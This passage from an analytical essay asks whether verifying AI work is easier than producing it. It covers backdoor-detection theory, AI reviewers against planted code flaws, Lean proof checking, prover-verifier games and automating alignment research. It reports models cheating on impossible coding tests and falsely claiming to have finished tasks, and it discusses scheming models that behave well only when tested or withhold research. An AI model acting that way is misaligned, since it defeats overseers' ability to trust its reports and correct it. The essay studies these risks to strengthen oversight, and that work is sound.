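2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the model so that its answer on the trigger changes, while its answers change on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and the altered model could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which came first.

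A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is by the largest number of inputs that such models can label in every possible way. The defender takes many small samples of the suspect model's answers, trains a new model on each, and has the new models vote on the suspicious input. If the suspect model disagrees with the majority, the defender objects. If the attacker altered one answer in a million, a sample of 200,000 has only about an 18% chance of including an altered one, so most samples would probably contain none. The method requires samples of that size to be enough to learn the task.

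Whether a defender with limited computing power can detect triggers depends on the type of model. If an efficient method can learn models of that type, the defender can also detect triggers efficiently. For decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, detection can be faster than learning. When inputs are uniformly random, a change that affects very few of them usually involves a long chain of questions, so the defender can just count the questions asked. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general programs of manageable size.

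They chose the problem as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly when it detects that it is no longer being trained. They acknowledge that the random trigger doesn't fit the analogy, since nothing would pick that model's bad behaviour at random. Retraining might also reproduce the behaviour, because training produced it. But developers would have records of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

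### How often reviewers catch planted flaws

In practice, attackers rarely need cryptography to get a flaw past a reviewer. In 2024, someone who had made honest contributions to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for years put a backdoor into it. The backdoor reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions before an engineer investigating slow logins found it by chance.

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers can catch planted flaws more reliably. Six AI models planted flaws in 14 widely used software libraries, and the researchers kept the 1,088 flaws that came with a working exploit. Three AI reviewers then tried to find and repair each flaw without seeing the exploit. A reviewer succeeded only if the exploit no longer worked on the code it returned. This test is more realistic than the flawed-code game of Engels and colleagues, because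 the flaws were in real projects and the reviewers could run the code.

Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The table shows the share that survived.

| What the reviewer received | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol | Survived all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change, by an attacker who knew only the task | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0 of 349 |
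| One change, by an attacker who also had the project's real solution | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 of 312 |
| A batch of 50–199 real changes, some of them altered | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 of 427 |

These results, particularly those in the top row, support the optimistic view that checking stays easier than producing. But they are average rates against attackers who had no chance to practise on the reviewers. Training a model against a fixed reviewer would favour the flaws in the last column.

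Reviewers did worse on batches partly because there was more to search. Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the same 143 flaws twice. It caught 80% in the full batch and 90% when they hid most of the changes that had no planted flaw. For more than a third of the flaws that Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol missed in batches, the reviewer had looked at none of the altered lines. Making reviewers read every changed line might therefore help, though nobody has tested this. Reviewers who wrote their own test inputs also missed fewer flaws, while passing the project's existing tests was only weak evidence that the code was sound.

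Using several reviewers helped, but less than you would expect from their individual rates. If the three reviewers' misses had been independent within each row of the table, all three would have missed about four flaws, but they all missed 28. Some of those flaws may have been harder for everyone to find, and the reviewers may also tend to miss the same kinds of flaws.

Running a program can expose flaws that reading its code misses. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. In 63 cases, some real and some constructed, Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on individual changes and 83% of runs on full releases. It detected every backdoor at least once in 20 runs, and false alarms were rare. Repeated runs help because each one tries different inputs. But they would probably do little against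 a backdoor that responds only to inputs its planter can produce, as in the black-box theorem.

Backdoors are much harder to find without the source code. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, asked AI agents to find them in compiled programs, whose machine instructions people can barely read. According to Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the best models located about 49% of the backdoors, up from 21% for the best model from March 2025.

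### What the searches cost

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, reviewing a change took less effort than planting a flaw. Depending on the model, the median attack took 17,000 to 91,000 tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), and the median review took 6,000 to 17,000. But a project has to review every change, and most contain no planted flaw. If one change in 1,000 contains a planted flaw that took 50,000 tokens to produce, and each review takes 10,000, the project uses 200 times as many tokens as the attacker.

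False alarms add to the work of checking. Yang and colleagues didn't measure them, so a reviewer in their experiment could have improved its score by deleting or rewriting code that was fine. In Quesma's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors but also flagged 17% of clean programs. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, that would mean about 350 false alarms for each backdoor found. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% at its highest setting and raised no false alarms. That makes it far more useful, but the benchmark's 33 tasks are too few to show that the model's false-alarm rate is as low as one in 1,000.

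A reviewer can also be right to reject a change but wrong about where the flaw is. In 79% of the cases where GPT-6-Sol failed to stop an exploit, it had rejected the change and then repaired the wrong part of the code. A project that discards rejected changes would have been safe in those cases, but one that accepts the repaired version would not.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in tools that only comment on code. One tool blocked a change that let users reach data from other people's projects, but the reason it gave was how the program displayed secrets. Fixing that would have left the real flaw in place. In a test on 12 previously unknown flaws in real projects, the researchers' own tool and a commercial one each blocked 10 of the changes, but the researchers' tool explained the flaw correctly in all 10 and the commercial one in only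 four. The comparison favours the researchers' tool, which had discovered the 12 flaws. Still, it shows that a reviewer's record of blocking bad changes can overstate how often it identifies the flaw correctly. That matters for the optimists' plan, in which a person confirms the specific flaw that a critic reports.

### Old bugs that nobody planted

AI systems have become very good at finding accidental bugs, including the one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* describes an early test in which AI agents found 17 new bugs in 188 open-source projects, but only about 2% of the total flaws. PentesterLab (2026) reports that by August 2026, a group of 45 agents at Anthropic was finding new vulnerabilities in 15 projects at a roughly constant rate. Many findings from such searches are still wrong. A July roundup, also from PentesterLab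 (2026), describes an AI bug-hunting system whose raw findings were about 80% false alarms. Adding a second agent to try to disprove them cut this to about 60%.

This success is evidence that AI makes flaws easier to find. Bugs that have survived for decades were in effect selected for getting past people, who had already removed the ones they could spot. But nobody adjusted these bugs to get past an AI reviewer.

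A bug hunter also shares an advantage with Anderson's attacker: finding any bug is enough, while someone checking for a planted flaw has to find that particular one. Anthropic kept finding bugs at a steady rate, which is encouraging for a bug hunter but suggests that many bugs were left.

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many bugs there are in total. If one search finds 60 bugs, another finds 50, and only 10 are on both lists, there are probably around 60 × 50 / 10 = 300. Anthropic's coordinated agents and a set of agents working separately found surprisingly few of the same bugs, which could mean that many bugs remained or that the two groups looked in different places. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither search could recognise, which a careful attacker would try to plant.

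Optimists can reply that a planted flaw has to survive every later search. An attacker can test it against today's reviewers but not next year's, and public code stays available for stronger models to examine. This is a good reason to keep searching old code. Later searches offer less protection when the code is used to train an AI model next week, before a better reviewer exists.

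## Accepting only work that can be checked

Searching for planted flaws leaves most of the effort to the checker, because a flaw could be anywhere. Leike's rule of rejecting work that lacks evidence shifts much of that effort to the producer. Christiano would send back unclear work, which is an informal version of this rule, but some flawed work looks clear. Mathematics has a stricter version, in which the producer writes out a complete proof and a program checks every step.

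### How a proof checker works

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) calls Lean the most popular software among mathematicians for checking proofs. An author gives Lean a statement and a proof, and a part of Lean called the *kernel* checks whether the proof establishes the statement.

The kernel applies a small set of logical rules. For example, if h is a proof of P and g is a proof of "if P, then Q", combining them gives a proof of Q. The kernel allows this only if P is exactly the same in both, and rejects the proof if h proves something that merely resembles P. Long proofs consist of many such steps.

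In complexity theory terms, the proof is a certificate. The kernel checks each step once, so its work grows roughly with the length of the proof, regardless of how long the author took to find it. The main exception is a step that requires a long calculation, because one short line can then take a lot of computing.

This kind of checking also finds the error in the obfuscated argument with one false piece in 1,024, because the kernel checks every piece. The author has to write out the whole argument, as in doubly-efficient debate, but the checker doesn't need an opponent to locate the error.

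Persuasive writing has no effect on a program that compares expressions, and a sound kernel won't accept an invalid proof. A hostile author therefore has three options: prove something other than what the reader has in mind, slip in an extra assumption, or find a bug in the kernel. Training a policy against a proof checker would favour the same three strategies.

### 17 million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It came as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

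The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with nearly 300,000 theorems.) Nobody had read the proof, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a checker called con-leche accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads. Another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. Alpöge and Claude had spent months finding the proof, so checking it took far less time than producing it.

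Sutherland ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The verdict depended on fixed programs that anyone can run again, not on Claude's judgement, which would have been a poor check on Claude's own work. Dozens of people reported compiling the code and getting the same exported file.

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, of a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. This is a success for AI models as critics, but it also shows that a conventional proof can remain in doubt for months while an expert works on it.

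On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted another version, also written with Claude. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. Much of the original length therefore came from how Claude first wrote the proof rather than from the theorem.

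### What people still had to check

Eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, especially one written by AI.

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

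Programs can do most of the work on the last three, but a person has to read the statement. For the Riemann proof, this meant reading about twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through clause by clause. The main line concerns the zeta function, ζ, and amounts to this:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Each condition needs thought. Without the condition excluding negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The condition s ≠ 1 is included because ζ is undefined at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which happens to give ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. The first formal version of the hypothesis omitted this condition until Buzzard and another mathematician pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false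 for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

So experts can overlook something even in a single line. But other experts noticed it, years of use had tested Mathlib's definitions, and twenty lines are few enough for many people to study closely. A reviewer with time to read 1,000 lines could read those twenty lines fifty times.

Some theorems take far more reading. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean. Stating it takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the same reviewer would get through less than a fifth of them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. He writes that the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

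That is good evidence against some mistakes but not others. Buzzard also gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove would not be caught this way, and it is the kind that a hostile author would choose or that training would favour.

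Axioms are simpler to check because Lean can list every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard ones. To confirm that the proof established the right theorem, the community stated the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved. This guards against an author redefining a term somewhere in 17 million lines. However, the two versions of the proof use different releases of Mathlib, and Sutherland had not formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent.

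### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepted a false one. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and it relied on a bug in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a second checker, which had an unrelated bug. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. He concludes that a second checker is still worth having, as long as both are up to date.

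In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) is less impressed by independent checkers. Paulson, who works on a rival system, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. This is a fair criticism of the record up to July. But Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug when Kumar published the proof, so a user with the latest version would have been much better protected.

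Since then, Lean's developers have added checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Con-ron, a version written in a different programming language, reduces that risk because the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

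Claude wrote con-leche and the proof about it, under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Someone who distrusted Claude could therefore worry about a model writing both the theorem and the checker. The best answer is that the Riemann proof also passed checkers written by other people in other languages. A hostile model would have had to find one proof that fooled all of them, though the Collatz case shows that a single proof can fool two checkers.

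The files can also be dangerous, because compiling Lean code can run other code on the checker's computer. Buzzard therefore isolates AI-written projects before opening them. For the Riemann proof, the communities checked an exported list of logical steps that contained no code to run.

Models are getting better at finding bugs in kernels, so this defence will need constant work. But searching a kernel for flaws is a much smaller task than searching every program or proof. Anderson thought people might find all the bugs in small, critical components, and a kernel is one of these. Each fix protects every later proof, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the improved checker.

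### Lean code without the theorem

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and Liu adds that it revised another fourteen.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for proof checkers. If the three shared one mistake, as the reports suggest, there was about a 55% chance that it would fall among papers without code even if having code made no difference.

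The Lean code did not always prove a paper's main result. Buzzard counted about 38 cases out of 290, or 13%, in which it didn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, and Buzzard saw no reason to think the remaining checks would fail. But anyone who assumed that a paper with Lean code had been proved would have accepted claims that no program had checked.

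Even when the code proves the right theorem, it may not support the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1.

The written proof factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

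Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate in the paper needs bounds on four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Turing's theorem, this is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about typical papers.

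A supervisor who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the paper, but the mismatch matters to one who wants to reuse the method or learn from the explanation. For the Riemann proof, there was no full explanation to compare, and mathematicians could be confident in the result long before they understood it. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with AI help, that reduced the argument to thirteen hypotheses but did not prove any of them outright.

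### Proofs about programs

Unlike testing, a machine-checked proof can cover every input to a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The starting point was *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many automatically generated inputs to see whether anything breaks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these programs would finish without crashing or misusing memory on any input under 64 MB. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

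The conjecture about coNP left open whether such proofs would be manageable. The proofs for these programs were manageable, though still very long. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean.

The guarantee covers only the code in the 123 libraries that those 239 programs use. It also assumes that a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system is accurate. Most importantly, it only rules out crashes. A library could still unpack a file into the wrong contents, or contain a backdoor that let an intruder in without disturbing anything else.

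### Flaws in the specification

A *specification* is the exact statement of what a program or proof is supposed to establish. The main objection to relying on proof checkers is that writing a good specification can be as hard as writing the program. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that nobody can verify a property without first specifying it.

Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the customer specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. If the customer adds that the output must be as long as the input, a program that returns only zeros satisfies both requirements. The customer has to specify that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the specification allows a program that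 takes a thousand years to run or sends a copy of the list to a stranger.

Every one of these programs could come with a valid proof, so the flaw is now in the specification rather than the program. Rewarding a policy for verified programs would push it toward the easiest program that satisfies the specification. If the policy also wrote the specification, training would favour specifications that were easy to satisfy and looked complete.

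Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that as proofs get easier to produce, choosing the specification, model and assumptions is becoming the hard part. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this view, but the sorting example suggests they are right. They were responding to an Anthropic engineer who had used Claude to turn code into formal models and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but say this kind of work doesn't yet show that the code is correct.

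The optimists' argument is strong when the specification is much shorter than the work. Flaws are easier to find in twenty lines than in 17 million, and a critic can help check those twenty lines. Some specifications can also be reused, as "never crashes" was for all 239 programs. Sometimes a slow, simple program can serve as the specification for a fast one, and the producer then has to prove only that the two always give the same output. A person may be able to read the slow program even if they could never have written the fast one.

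How well this works depends on how easily the task can be specified. A specification for sorting needs only two conditions, and the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line using a well-tested library. A specification for a whole banking system would be long, and its writers would forget some requirements. Nobody knows how to write one for "make this page nicer to use". Proof checkers are therefore most useful for parts of a system whose purpose can be stated briefly and rarely changes, such as the code that decides who may read a file.

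The effort of supplying proofs used to be another serious objection, but it is becoming less of one. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of the theorem in 11 days. Both projects started from a known proof, and Claude had a much larger library to build on. Even so, the alignment tax for a developer who insists on formal proofs is much smaller than it was a few years ago.

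### Training for solutions that people can follow

When there is no formal specification, a developer can still train a policy to write work that is easier to check. An early experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues' *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), tried this with school mathematics problems. It used a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

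1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They knew the right answers, and included solutions from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for incorrect solutions that did so.

The sneaky prover deliberately produces hidden flaws so that the next verifier can learn to catch them. Over the rounds, new sneaky provers generally needed more training to find a trick that fooled the verifier.

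For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover solely to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

During the verifier game, the helpful prover became more accurate and contractors got better at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and much more often correct. But it never became as accurate as the prover trained only on right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. It applies to all the work, including solutions that would have been right anyway.

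In a pilot study with design flaws, sneaky solutions became harder for contractors to judge. If the result holds, solutions that fool a small model also tend to fool a hurried person. That would be useful for training critics, but the game would also produce a model that is good at misleading people.

The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust either. The researchers couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. If so, a model that keeps improving will eventually become too strong for any fixed verifier to check.

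This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an easy problem. The contractors had very little time, and the researchers had an answer key for every question. Making work look checkable may also achieve little unless an adversary tests it, as DeepMind found when it required short numbered steps.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the tax by reasoning in any form and then writing a separate proof for the reader. The Riemann proof roughly fit this pattern, since nobody had to follow Claude's reasoning to check the result. In informal work, a judge would still have to assess the separate explanation, and training could still favour explanations whose flaws the judge misses.

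## Research with no decisive test

A proof checker works because someone has stated exactly what the proof must establish. Alignment researchers often can't define success that precisely, and they may disagree about a result even after studying it. Yet optimists plan to hand most of this research to AI systems, which requires people to be able to judge it.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike calls a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success, so that experts reliably agree on which answers are right. Proving a stated theorem and writing the code for an already designed experiment are crisp tasks. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, such as what a research paper implies.

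Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Few people could define exactly what makes something a bus, but nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph shows one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, is therefore mostly about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the aether. Most 19th-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through this medium, and the field abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

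Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research depends on judgements that have no decisive test. Researchers have to decide what a test shows about how a model would behave where it could do serious harm, and then combine many such results into a single verdict on whether the model is safe to deploy.

The optimistic case depends on checking being much easier than producing for this research in particular. In AXRP's 2023 interview, Leike said he would want AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which could multiply output by 100 or 1,000. People would then spend much of their time judging results. If judging a result takes a person a tenth as long as producing one, and people judge every result, their output can grow at most tenfold, however fast the AI works. If judging takes just as long as producing, output can't grow at all. Leike claims that checking is much easier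 than producing in alignment research, even if there are exceptions in other fields.

### Whether researchers could convince one another

Leike defended that claim in an online discussion of his plan in 2022. He argued that if alignment proposals were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would be in trouble even without AI, because anyone who found a good proposal would struggle to convince others that it was worth using.

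This shows that the field can't make progress unless evaluation works to some extent. It is weaker evidence about proposals written by AI. One participant pointed out that human authors make honest mistakes but are unlikely to have chosen a proposal because it looks secure when it isn't, so readers rely partly on the authors' honesty. Another thought that researchers convince each other too easily, since informal arguments with hidden flaws have often persuaded people in philosophy and cryptography. If so, researchers can reach agreement without being good at evaluation.

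Christiano replied to this sceptic that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than designing one, and recognising an attack is easier than inventing one. The sceptic answered that designing the cipher AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to recognise a good cipher, and that nobody has proved AES secure even now. The sceptic's comparison includes the work of developing the field's standards, which Christiano's takes for granted. Alignment researchers still have most of that work to do, so the sceptic's comparison is more relevant here.

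Christiano thought alignment fell between two kinds of field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good answer is far easier than finding one. In other fields, everything rests on complicated judgements, and searching for clever arguments contributes little. He thought different strands of alignment research fell at different points between the two. One objection was that evaluation is easy only where a field has precise definitions of what it studies, and that alignment doesn't have them yet. Christiano answered that good definitions are themselves easier to recognise than to come up with.

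Another argument was that, of all possible ten-page proposals, far more would look good to a reviewer than would both look good and be good, because being good is an extra and demanding condition. Christiano objected that this applies equally to proposals written by people, whatever the reviewer's skill, so it can't settle how hard evaluation is. He thought fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but he expected good work to become the easier of the two quite quickly as reviews get longer and well-informed critics point out holes. This was an intuition, but it suggests measuring how review length and critics' help affect which is easier.

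Leike distinguished a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that unaided people will almost never accept a bad proposal. Rejecting good proposals is acceptable, because an AI system can always write more. He thought the strong claim was probably false, but he was optimistic about the weak one, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them with the same help. The weak claim is enough to make delegation worthwhile, but it doesn't limit how many bad proposals people accept, and a single one could do great harm.

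### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which AI agents and people study the next, more capable model and estimate the probability that it is *scheming*, that is, pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor.

The paper assumes throughout that the agents doing the research are not scheming or sabotaging it, so better evidence that today's models mean well would not undermine its argument. It is concerned with safety assessments that are convincing but wrong, and it sets aside cases where researchers fail to find a solution and know it.

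The paper's data on current models come from the companies' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes produce misleading work. They are weaker evidence that people would miss it in research, because someone caught every one of these cases and, according to the paper, many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

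The paper gives five reasons to expect AI's errors to be harder to spot than human ones, and supports them mainly with argument. The first is that training for approval leaves behind the errors reviewers tend to miss. The closest data come from the earlier experiment, where students accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained for approval, but those programs were clearly right or wrong and the students worked under time pressure.

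Reviewers may also face mistakes that no human colleague would make. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. This mistake is easy to fix once someone thinks of it.

Correlated evidence is the most convincing of the five because it can be a problem even when every study is done well. Suppose researchers start with a 20% chance that a model is scheming and run ten studies. Each study always clears an honest model and wrongly clears a scheming one 30% of the time. If all ten clear the model and their errors are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 680,000. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that every study clears a scheming model if the assumption is false. Each study can still have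 a 30% error rate overall, but the chance that the model is scheming after all ten clear it is about 1 in 41. Another hundred studies that share the assumption would barely change that chance.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training. Evidence that AI models make similar mistakes supports this part of the argument, although it comes from shorter tasks.

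Such connections are harder to trace when there are more papers. Ten papers form 45 pairs and 1,000 papers form 499,500, and some dependencies appear only among three or more papers. How much this matters depends on how many papers are needed to reach the final verdict.

The last reason is a forecast that aligning a far more capable system may require arguments people can't follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from enormous amounts of data. A formal proof would let people rely on an argument they couldn't follow, but only if they could state formally what it means for a model to be safe.

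### Fuzzy judgements inside crisp tasks

Leike is less worried that fuzzy tasks will delay automation. In *Alignment is not solved*, he lists areas where researchers can already measure progress, including training strong models with weak supervision and testing safeguards with automated attacks. He suggests that if models can't tell which ideas are worth pursuing, they could try many of them, and people could pick out the most interesting findings for the models to replicate.

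Pfau objected in a comment that researchers can't separate the fuzzy part from the rest of the work. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. Researchers can't double-check all of those choices, and copies of the same model may make them badly in the same way. Leike replied that most such choices don't matter much. He agreed that correlated errors were a worry, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to correct the models' instructions when they noticed a pattern of errors.

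Leike's reply works for patterns that people notice. Replication protects well against luck, but if the same model repeats an experiment with the same mistaken assumption, it will probably get the same result.

### What experiments can settle

The most detailed reply to this kind of pessimism is *Can we safely automate alignment research?* by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether its new predictions come true. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal methods and have to "just think about it". His main examples are philosophy and speculation about the future, where he considers humanity's record much weaker.

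Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science. It has an advantage over biology, because researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model and repeat an experiment quickly. Alignment research also has a conceptual part, which includes describing dangers that nobody can test for yet and judging the overall case that a system is safe.

His main proposal is to automate the empirical part first and use it to improve how people judge the rest. Researchers could insert errors into philosophical arguments and measure whether a critic or a debate exposes them. They could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the trend to predict its behaviour on problems they can't. They could also have models forecast events in a simulated society and then run the simulation. Planted errors may differ from natural ones here too, but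 these experiments would replace some of the guesswork about which methods work.

Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge a piece of work by its contents alone. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary person would find it hard to invent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be weak evidence. Evidence about how a model was trained and how it behaves elsewhere can therefore partly make up for what a reviewer can't check in its research. But a scheming model could behave well whenever it expected a test, so this approach depends on ruling out scheming first. Scheming would also make direct review harder, since a model could withhold its best alignment research while doing other work well.

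A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that normal science depends on conceptual work much more than the essay allows. The commenter had found very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, and choosing between them requires working out what each experiment measured. Carlsmith agreed that people have to interpret results, but said that in normal science they can keep going back to experiments as they interpret them. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell that an AI trained to produce checkable insights wasn't constantly missing other insights. This question is harder to answer because an experiment can only test an idea that someone has already proposed.

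### When the failure comes after deployment

Science often corrects its mistakes because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this. Nobody can safely put a possibly misaligned model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. If the safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may learn this only after deployment, when it is too late to correct the mistake.

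Carlsmith accepts that the stakes differ. An AI company that misjudges an idea for making models more capable loses a training run and tries again. But he doesn't think that avoiding a disastrous test leaves people with only philosophy to rely on. Engineers judge the safety of rockets and nuclear plants without first letting each design fail, because they understand the technology well enough to apply what they know to a new case.

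The comparison with engineering shows that people can know something about a case they haven't tested. It is less reassuring for AI, because engineers can test parts until they break, and parts don't behave differently when tested, but a more capable model might. According to Bowkis and colleagues, researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people, whose misbehaviour is often obvious or openly stated in their reasoning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Small steps between generations make that more plausible, but someone still has to judge each step before the result is known.

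Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other sciences have similar evaluation problems, which gives companies commercial reasons to solve them. In the same LessWrong discussion, he conceded that research on making AI more capable may still be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers could then have a much stronger model before they had a reliable way to assess it, so he also wants them to be able to slow down.

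### AI research scored against known answers

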